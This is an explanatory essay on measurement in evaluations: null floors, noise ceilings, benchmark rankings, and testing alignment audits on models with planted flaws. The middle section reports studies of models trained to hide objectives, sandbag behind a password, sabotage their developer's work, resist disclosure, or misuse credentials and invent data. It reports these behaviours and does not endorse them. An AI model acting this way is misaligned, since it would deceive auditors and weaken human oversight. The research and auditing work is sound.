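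Shi and colleagues also argue that global convergence remains possible, because calibrating the best score across many layers can remove a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.62 and a floor of 0.50, and another has a CKA of 0.61 and a floor of 0.60. Calibration compares the highest real value, 0.62, with the highest null value, about 0.60, and gives a score of only 0.05. The first pair alone would score 0.24. The highest floor comes from layers with a high effective dimension, but the models may be most alike at other layers.

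For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so neither figure is very reliable on its own, but Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the layers in advance and using the floor for those layers.

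Koepke and colleagues question the evidence from neighbours too. With only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not resemble it closely, so two models can agree because there are no better candidates. When they searched 15 million pictures instead, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The chance level fell much further, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the floor. (The paper gives a ratio of 800, which would fit a collection of one million.) But models with identical representations would score 1 on a collection of any size, so a value far above the floor can still be a long way from convergence.

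Shi and colleagues reply that this fall is at least partly due to scale. With more pictures, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each item, which makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. But they also found that agreement improved much less with stronger language models on a million pictures, and that the improvement levelled off for recent models on the original test. Overall, there is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories of similarity, but little evidence that they converge on the same distances.

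### The noise ceiling

A perfect system does not always score 1, so Koepke and colleagues compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between models of the same kind. The two were close for broad categories, but vision and language models agreed much less than models of the same kind on the overall organisation of the data. The noise ceiling serves a similar purpose when the reference data are noisy. If the ceiling in the opening example is 0.80 instead of 1, a reading of 0.62 covers (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 40% of the available range, not 24%.

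Neuroscientists use noise ceilings to judge how well a model predicts brain recordings. The recordings vary even when a person sees the same picture again, and no model can predict that variation. If the repeatable part of the response has variance S and the noise in one recording has variance E, the highest possible correlation with the average of n recordings is

√(S / (S + E/n)).

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single recording and 0.71 for an average of four. A model that correlates at 0.50 with that average reaches about 71% of the ceiling.

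Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the same noisy recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the common methods on synthetic recordings with known ceilings, then compared the patterns with real data from brain scans and scalp electrodes. For averaged recordings, one method measures how much repeated responses to the same stimulus vary and subtracts that noise from the variance of the average. It was accurate when every repetition contained the same underlying response, except that it overestimated weak signals in short recordings. In those cases the noise estimate can exceed the total variance, and replacing the negative results with zero raises the average estimate.

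When the underlying response also varied, the same method underestimated the ceiling because it treated real differences as noise. Such variation is likely when each recording comes from a different person, as in a dataset of 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock*. The error shrinks as the number of recordings grows. For predictions of single recordings, some researchers correlate each recording with the average of all recordings, including itself. This gives an upper limit if the response is constant and the recording is not unusually quiet, but in the simulations with varying responses, it fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more recordings.

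An underestimated ceiling makes a model look better than it is. If the true ceiling is 0.71 but the estimate is 0.60, a model with a correlation of 0.50 appears to reach 83% of the maximum instead of 70%. Maier and colleagues suggest that a similar error may explain why published models often exceed their estimated ceilings. When only a lower limit on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that limit, capped at 1. If 0.60 were the lower limit here, the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.83. This interval is wide, but the data may not support a narrower one, since Maier and colleagues found that simulations with different true ceilings could produce the same estimates.

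### Rankings and absolute scores

Some researchers doubt that absolute values matter much. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models. His evidence comes largely from image recognition. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the designs ranked in the same order, although accuracies generally do not carry over between datasets.

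Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a similar result from 2019. When researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet, accuracies fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. If a benchmark only has to show which of two designs is better, an error that affects both equally doesn't change the result.

Hardt says this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, where adding weak models can change the order at the top. Language models also differ in how much of their training resembled the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two mathematics benchmarks ranked models differently, but agreed much better after every model had practised on the task. Rewording the test can also change rankings. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrote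 the English test texts for embedding models, which turn text into numbers. Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings averaged 0.555, so about 22% of model pairs swapped places, assuming no ties. Rankings from repeated rewrites agreed more closely with each other than with the original, so random variation between rewrites was not the main cause.

A null floor has no effect on a ranking if it is the same for every system and the metric still rises with the true value. When all models answer the same multiple-choice questions, for example, guessing doesn't favour any of them. But a ranking of networks by CKA can be wrong, because the floor depends on each network's size. On 1,000 inputs, a pair of networks with 4,000 independent features each and a true similarity of 0.10 would score 0.82, while a pair with 250 features each and a true similarity of 0.40 would score 0.52. The same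 problem arises when a ranking combines calibration errors from samples of different sizes, or compares the best of 50 attempts by one system with the best of five by another.

The repeat floor matters for every ranking, because neighbouring models may be too close to separate. A ranking can still be informative when the differences between individual scores are uncertain. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well 12 models predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and shuffling the scores showed that chance would rarely produce such agreement (p = 0.0002). Yet the scores on real changes did not show at the 5% level that the models differed (p = 0.07). These results are compatible, because agreement between two rankings is evidence that neither set of scores provides alone. But the 95% interval for the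 correlation ran from 0.50 to 0.92, so the benchmark may predict the real order much less well than 0.92 suggests.

Some decisions depend on a system's score rather than its rank. Koyejo distinguishes developers, who mainly need to know whether a change is an improvement, from people who have to decide whether a system is safe to use. A regulator who knows only that one model ranks above another on a safety test cannot tell whether either is safe enough. If approval requires a score of at least 0.60, and a system with none of the required property would average 0.50, then a system that scores 0.62 passes even though 0.50 of its score is the floor.

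## Testing alignment evaluations on models with planted behaviours

No one knows how often a commercial language model deceives its users or sabotages their work, so evaluators have no true rate against which to check an alignment evaluation. Researchers therefore train a model to have a known flaw, such as flattering every user, and see whether an audit finds it. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The share of planted flaws that the audit finds is its *detection rate*. Researchers can also run the same audit on clean models, which lack the flaw, and the share it flags is its *false positive rate*, or null floor. Neither rate means much without the other, because an audit that flagged every model would have a perfect detection rate.

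### Finding the planted behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. With only four teams, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 30% to 95%. The game did not include a model without a hidden objective, so it could not show how often teams would report one that did not exist.

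People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the people with an AI agent, which found the same model's objective in 13% of runs. When they ran many agents in parallel and combined the findings, the rate rose to 42%. The null floor for that rate has to come from repeating the whole procedure on a clean model, as with the best of many layers. A second agent, which writes tests for a behaviour the researcher names, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so its success rate for those is lower than 88%.

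Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of further training to make the models less likely to admit the behaviour when asked, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. To check that the planting had worked, they tested every model on 50 scenarios, and all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model.

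An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results. "Scaffolded" means a second model wrote many varied inputs for the agent.

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
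| With scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| With scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| With scaffolded prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
| With summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| With steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each percentage comes from 896 runs but only 14 behaviours, so it is less certain than the number of runs suggests. The ten guesses also create a null floor. If each guess had a 2% chance of matching an unrelated behaviour, at least one of ten independent guesses would match 18% of the time, which is half the rate for ordinary conversation. An evaluator could measure this floor without any new audits by using a permutation null, which compares the guesses about each model with the behaviours planted in the others.

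The floor probably differs between tools, because tools change what the agent guesses. In about half of the runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it went on to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never considered in runs without Petri. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. On a model with no planted behaviour, the same admissions could easily lead to a false positive.

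### What happens on clean models

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present Anthropic's tool for measuring a behaviour that the researcher describes. The tool generates scenarios, runs them on the model, and has a judge model score each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. To validate the tool, they gave Claude models written instructions to show one of ten quirks, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the results with a baseline of the same models without instructions. Each comparison used 50 conversations per model, and they repeated it three times.

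Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often as the instructed one. The uninstructed model is an imperfect baseline because it is an ordinary model and may already have some of the behaviours. Bloom's reports on uninstructed models described concerning emotional bonding in 40% of conversations and a high tendency to hard-code answers to programming tests in 42%. Some of these findings may be false positives, and comparing the two versions cannot show how many.

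Human labels can separate them, and Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 other conversations by hand. The scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels. But a rank correlation does not give a false positive rate. A judge that added two points to every score would have the same correlation and flag many more conversations at the threshold of 7. The validation also used the same description to instruct the quirky model and to specify what Bloom should look for, so it tested whether Bloom can measure a known behaviour, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

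*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested false positives more severely. It studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. The password supplied the ground truth, because a model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points. The other three models did not sandbag, but two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so its scores would look low for its apparent size.

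A second team had 160 person-hours to find which models were sandbagging, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
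| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were over 90% confident that every clean model was sandbagging, and they concluded that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The Wilson interval for three false positives out of three is 44% to 100%. The first team chose these clean models to look suspicious, so the interval does not apply to ordinary clean models. In an easier practice game, the auditors' methods mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

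The second phase shows that even a good detection method needs a null floor. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The team had not had time to train one of them, Oak, on the relevant test, but later analysis confirmed the result for it too. But the same training also improved some clean models, so an auditor who sees a score rise by eight points needs to know how much clean models typically improve before calling the rise evidence of sandbagging.

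*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported a better result on an easier problem. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two clean versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which were which then spent up to two hours on the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. Labelling the models by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

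The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but averaging obscured them because all five models sometimes behaved erratically. Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the models with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. However, both clean models also scored significantly higher than the production version, so a threshold based on it could well have flagged them too. The appropriate null system is a clean model with similar training, for the same reason that shuffled brain recordings were a better null than random numbers.

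The definition of the behaviour also affects the noise floor. Treutlein and colleagues' judge found cases in the clean models when told to look for any flaw that might be subtle sabotage, but none when told to look only for clear sabotage, such as destructive actions that could not be mistakes. The stricter definition lowers the noise floor but requires more data, because the sabotaging models did not always act so openly. If 1% of a model's conversations contain clear sabotage, an evaluator needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

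### Correcting a reported rate

Many alignment evaluations report how often a judge model flags a behaviour. Suppose the judge flags a share q of transcripts. It flags a share d of those that contain the behaviour and a share f of those that do not. Then

q = true rate × d + (1 − true rate) × f,

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (q − f) / (d − f).

If the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.5% of transcripts, the corrected rate is (1.5 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 0.6%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false.

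Even 0.6% may be too high, because the evaluator has to estimate f. If f comes from 5 flags in 500 clean transcripts, its exact 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected rate is 1.5% at the lower end and negative at the upper end, so the reported 1.5% may consist entirely of false positives. Sampling error in q adds to the uncertainty. If q comes from 15 flags in 1,000 transcripts, the difference between q and f is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6 points.

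When the behaviour is rare, the corrected rate depends much less on the detection rate d than on the false-positive rate f. Changing d from 80% to 60% raises the corrected rate only from 0.6% to 0.8%, while changing f from 1% to 1.5% reduces it to zero. An evaluator with a fixed budget for human labels should therefore spend most of it on clean transcripts. In this example, the error in the corrected rate is smallest with about 39 clean transcripts for every one that contains the behaviour. Even if the flagged rate q were known exactly, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean transcripts for an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is above zero.

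Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models, adds a confidence interval, and proposes a way to split labelling between the two kinds of example that narrows the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely distinguish good transcripts from bad. For example, if d is 30% and f is 20%, an error of one percentage point in q changes the corrected rate by ten percentage points.

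The 2026 paper also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on a sample of the tested model's transcripts and uses the judge to refine the result:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all the other transcripts − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find the behaviour in 0.6% of the sample, and the judge flags 1.4% of the sample and 1.5% of the others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.6% + (1.5% − 1.4%) = 0.7%. The evaluator chooses λ to reduce the variance, so λ is near zero when the judge adds little information.

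PPI++ needs human labels for the model being tested, whereas an evaluator can reuse the Rogan-Gladen error rates from other models if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. This assumption may not hold, because in the sandbagging game odd habits that had no effect on clean models' abilities made them look as if they were sandbagging. If a new model's style raises the false positive rate f from 1% to 1.5%, an evaluator who uses the old figure will report a true rate of 0.6% for a model that never misbehaves. A small sample of human labels for each new model would help detect this change.

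Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested judges on human-labelled logs of AI agents. With the false positive rate set to 5%, the best judges caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging. They conclude that such judges are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. For example, if 100 of 100,000 logs contain sandbagging, the best judges will flag about 80 of them and miss about 20, while also flagging about 5,000 clean logs.

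Their conclusion about estimating frequency holds only when the behaviour is fairly common. In the same example, the judge flags 5.08% of logs, compared with 5.00% if there were no sandbagging. To tell these two rates apart, the evaluator would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If 10% of the logs contained sandbagging, the judge would flag 12.5%, and an error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate would hardly matter.

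The correction also requires transcripts that represent the situations of interest. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described three kinds of evidence: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing substitute data without telling the user, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, which covers the same post, reports that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how common such behaviour is in practice. Correcting for the judge's errors would give the true rate only among transcripts that the agents had steered towards misbehaviour.

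Fixed tests can be unrepresentative too, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

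### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted flaws is useful only if real flaws are about as hard to find. There is good evidence that many planted flaws are too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

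Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace, because every training example shares the same subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. An interpretability tool could do well on planted flaws by detecting this trace of narrow training instead of the flaws themselves. A flaw that arises during broad training might leave no such trace.

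*AuditBench* shows how much the planting method matters. It planted the same 14 behaviours in each group of models. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of them in the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training against disclosure. This difference is larger than the gap between the best tool and ordinary conversation. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested tools only on the easiest group would therefore choose some that don't help on the hardest.

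*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined this dependence with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in a small model whose original training data are public. It varied the training objective, whether the quirk's data were mixed with other text, and whether they were used during the original training or after it. Its main conclusion is that how easily interpretability methods can read a quirk depends strongly on these choices.

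Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *Your model organisms might be fried*, an informal research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, reports that most of the planted models it tested did well on a standard knowledge test but had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. The team also collected 18,584 answers from smaller *AuditBench* models trained on documents, and 15.2% of them mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents. In a sample of these mentions, 41% had no connection to the question, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. These figures imply that around 3% of all answers revealed the behaviour when the question had nothing to do with it. An auditor who asked 100 such questions would almost certainly see it at least once.

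These leaks are less damaging to *AuditBench* than they seem. The team left out the system prompt that the benchmark normally uses, and one of the benchmark's developers replied that its main results come from the larger Llama models. Another commenter argued that the behaviours are too prominent for a hard auditing test but that the models are otherwise reasonable assistants. But independent researchers reported in the same discussion that a tool designed to expose such leaks raised the average detection rate on *AuditBench* to 73%, compared with 58% for the best tool in the original study. Much of that gain may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted.

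Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might write down its plan where a monitor could read it, though it might also adapt to resist detection. Training a model not to disclose a planted flaw similarly makes the flaw harder to find, because it removes evidence that an accidental flaw might leave visible.

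Better planting methods may narrow the gap. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking that the model has the intended behaviour, that it has kept its other abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. They planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases. Training on preferences between pairs of answers kept the models closer to the original than training on example answers did, and merging models preserved abilities better still. These checks can rule out obvious damage, but a model could pass all three and still differ from one whose bias came from its ordinary training data.

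Auditors who miss a planted flaw that was unusually easy to find would probably miss a natural version too, but finding it is much weaker evidence that they would find the natural one. The automated agent's failure to identify two overt saboteurs is therefore more informative than its success with the third. An evaluator who uses the detection rate for planted flaws to correct a reported rate should also allow for natural flaws being harder to detect. In the earlier example, if the judge catches 80% of planted cases but only 40% of natural ones, the corrected rate rises from 0.6% to 1.3%.

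## What a test on synthetic systems cannot show

A metric that works on systems a tester built may not work on the ones an evaluator cares about, and the difference between planted and natural flaws is one example of this problem. For this reason, failing an easy recovery test is usually stronger evidence about a metric than passing it. Suppose a metric that works on real systems has a 95% chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 70% chance, because the easy system lacks whatever makes that metric fail on real ones. An evaluator who initially gives the metric a 50% chance of working on real systems should raise that to 58% after a pass and lower it to 14% after a failure.

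### Replacing the brain with a known network

Neuroscientists score artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings, and often treat the top scorer as the best model of the brain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether such scores can identify the right design by replacing the brain with a target whose design was known, an image-recognition network. It compared the target with six candidates of very different designs, including one with the same design as the target. In all but one case, the matching candidate and the target came from different random starting points.

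They tested two scores. The first uses linear regression to predict each unit in the target from the candidate's activations, and takes the median correlation between predicted and actual values. The right design scored highest for most layers, but for several layers in three of the networks another design scored higher. When the target was ResNet18, in which signals only travel forwards, CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, sometimes scored higher. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain would wrongly infer that the brain area used feedback. The second score was CKA, the similarity measure from the section on null floors. The right design always scored highest on CKA, although some other designs came close.

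These conditions were easier than those in any brain experiment. The data had no noise, the researchers recorded 3,000 units per layer, and the right answer was among the candidates. In a second experiment, the right answer was no longer among them. The researchers compared three targets with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none of which had exactly the target's design, and tested whether the target's own family scored higher. For one convolutional target, ResNet34, the families did not differ significantly on seven layers with CKA and on six with regression. CKA made no errors in the first test, but it did not always distinguish the families in the second, which is closer to the question neuroscientists ask.

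Han and colleagues also recommend natural images, because pictures of textures and noise distinguished the designs less well. This evidence is weaker, since the texture set had only 135 images while the others had at least 3,000, and the number of images could explain some of the difference. Standard CKA has a higher null floor with fewer images, which makes all candidates look more alike.

### When the test is at fault

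If a metric fails, its defenders can reply that the synthetic system was unrealistic. If the test is so odd that even a good metric has only a 75% chance of passing, a failure lowers an evaluator's confidence that the metric is good from 50% to just 45%. Chatterjee and Barber proved that every estimator of calibration error fails on some system, so failing on one system is not enough to reject a metric.

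One example of an unfair test uses a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes and whose neural circuit is fully known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) scored models of the circuit by how accurately they forecast the activity of 36 neural units. The true circuit, when run without its visual input, forecast worse than a baseline that assumed average activity would continue. Without input the circuit falls silent, whereas the stripes had kept the recorded activity going. When the input was restored, the error fell almost to zero. Someone who ran only the test without the input might have concluded that forecast error cannot identify the right model.

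When a metric fails on a synthetic system, the best response is to find the cause and ask whether real systems share it. In Han and colleagues' test, regression probably failed because it is flexible enough to fit one design's activations to another's, and it is just as flexible with brain recordings. SCR's failure when 500 latents are removed to erase one concept is also hard to dismiss, because removing that many would probably damage other concepts in a real autoencoder too.

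### Missing structure

A synthetic system may lack the feature that causes a metric to fail. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examines a test developed on brain recordings. One theory of consciousness predicts that a faint sound either becomes available across the brain or does not, so responses to the same faint sound should form two clusters instead of varying smoothly. The test checks which pattern fits better. Van Rooyen applied the test's statistical models to simulated responses from a language model, with the number of clues about an unnamed concept taking the place of loudness. The responses varied smoothly in all 12,000 datasets, but the test found two clusters in 989 of them.

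The errors arose because the test's smooth model gives every item the same threshold, the strength at which the response rises, but some concepts need more clues than others. At any given number of clues, some concepts are above their thresholds and others below, so the combined responses form two clusters even if each concept's own response rises smoothly. Of the 989 errors, 651 came from the 1,000 datasets with the widest spread of thresholds, an error rate of 65%. The rate at the other eleven settings averaged 3%, so an evaluator who simulated only those would have had little warning that it could be so much higher.

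An adapted version of the test made no such errors and detected two clusters in 599 of the 600 datasets that had them, though these were easy cases. Its confidence intervals were still too narrow at six of the twelve smooth settings. Van Rooyen also stresses that error rates cannot show whether two clusters mean the same thing in a language model as in a brain.

Synthetic test data can change a ranking too. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested object-detection systems on real drone photographs and on AI-generated ones. For debris on roads, all four systems scored lower on the generated images but kept the same order. For people and vehicles, the detector that came first of four on real photographs came last on generated ones, which reversed the order of three of the six pairs.

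The generated images in the second case had too few small objects. In three of the five scenarios, at most about 1% of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of objects in real photographs of the same scenario. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that this caused the reversal. The detectors' real test photographs came from a different collection, with other kinds of scene, which could also have changed the order. Even the real ranking is uncertain, because the four detectors scored within 2.2 points of one another on the real photographs and the researchers calculated no error bars for this case.

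### Tuning to the test

Developers who keep adjusting an estimator until it does well on a fixed set of synthetic systems may fit it to the peculiarities of those systems. A similar problem arose with models in the zebrafish study, where Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and improve hundreds of forecasting programs, guided by the programs' error on three patterns of moving stripes. The best program beat established forecasting methods on new data from those patterns. But programs from this search failed on a fourth pattern that it had not used, because they relied on statistical shortcuts instead of the circuit's mechanism. Giving the search the connections between units solved the problem. A developer who tunes an estimator should set aside whole types of synthetic system for the final test, since new datasets from the same types would not reveal this failure.

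A method can also depend on knowledge available only in a simulation. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) found that linear regression predicted one simulated network from another only moderately well, even when the two differed only in their random seed. Much of the error came from the *activation function*, a fixed curve that each layer applies to its output. Their method reverses this curve, fits a linear map and applies the curve again. It was better than regression both at matching the same layer across networks and at telling layers apart. The best results required the exact curve used in the simulated networks. Nobody knows the equivalent for real neurons, and an approximate version improved on regression by less.

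### Different truths, same data

Some questions have several possible answers that would produce the same data, as Maier and colleagues found with noise ceilings. They count a person's reproducible response as signal, even if nobody else shares it, because a model fitted to that person could predict it.

Suppose four people each watch a film once. The response they share has a variance of 1, and everything else in each recording has a variance of 4. This remainder is some mixture of personal response and noise, which cannot be separated using a single viewing if both fluctuate in similar ways. The usual method treats the whole remainder as noise. The table shows the ceiling for predicting the average of the four recordings, and how a model with a correlation of 0.50 would compare.

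| Personal response | Noise | Estimated ceiling | True ceiling | Share of true ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 50% |

The true ceiling for averaged recordings could in principle be anywhere from the estimate to 1, and many parameter settings in Maier and colleagues' simulations fit the same estimates. Even a simulation that reproduces the real data perfectly is therefore only one plausible explanation of the data.

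Adding viewers narrows the gap for averaged recordings but not for single ones, where the three cases have true ceilings of 0.45, 0.77 and 1.00 however many people take part. Showing each person the film twice would help, because the personal response should recur while the noise changes, though people may respond differently the second time. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) similarly argues that passive recordings alone are not enough to determine how a brain will respond to stimulation, so researchers also need recordings made under sufficiently varied inputs.

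### More varied and more realistic systems

A tester can reduce the risk of missing structure by varying the synthetic system, but can vary only the features they think of. Van Rooyen varied thresholds, and *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) repeats a recovery test with increasing noise to compare how well different sets of images identify the true model.

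*Semi-synthetic* data takes much of its structure from real data and its known truth from a fitted model. Roelofs and colleagues' simulated classifiers were of this kind. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used the approach to extend Han and colleagues' question to noisy human behaviour. Their data came from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. The researchers did the following:

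1. Fit each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices, using a linear transformation of the model's features.
2. Adjust the randomness of each model's choices to match that of real people, whose choices agreed with the majority of other people 67.8% of the time.
3. Generate artificial choices from one model.
4. Fit all 20 models to the artificial choices from scratch, and check whether the model that generated them predicts new choices best.

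The procedure identified the right model less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Choosing a model at random would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, because one model, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, often won on data that other models had generated. A win for it on human data would therefore be weaker evidence than a win for a model that rarely wins by mistake.

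Restricting how far each model could adapt made the right one easier to identify but lowered the accuracy of predictions about real people. The researchers measured identification on synthetic data generated under the same restriction, so they tested the strict methods only where those methods' assumptions held. Avitan and Golan also call success in such a test "necessary but insufficient", because the true model of human perception is not among the candidates in a real study.

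### Relations that must hold

Testers who do not know a true value may still know how it has to change. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) uses this idea to test estimates of the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. This rate is above zero when the labels are uncertain. If a blurred photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat, even the best guess will be wrong 30% of the time.

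They extend FeeBee, a 2021 method that adds a known amount of noise to the labels. One version works with the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates on the two classes. The tester replaces a fraction ν of the labels, chosen at random, with random labels that have the same proportion of each class as the original data. Any guess has a balanced error of one half on labels unrelated to the items, so if the best achievable error was t, it becomes

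(1 − ν)t + ν/2.

The tester does not know t, but t must lie between zero and the error of the best existing classifier. If that classifier has an error of 0.20, the formula gives a range for every noise level. The table also shows an estimator that is always 0.05 too high, assuming t is 0.10.

| Labels replaced | Possible range | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
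| 50% | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.45 to 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The estimate looks plausible on the original data, but falls outside the possible range once the tester replaces more than half the labels. A procedure that always returned 0.10 would fail with even fewer labels replaced. The bootstrap would not detect either problem. An estimator's score in this test is how far its estimates fall outside the range, averaged across many noise levels, so lower is better.

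Some biases still go undetected. An estimator that responds correctly to the noise, but behaves as if t were 0.15 instead of 0.10, will return 0.325 with half the labels replaced and 0.465 with 90% replaced, and will always stay within the range.

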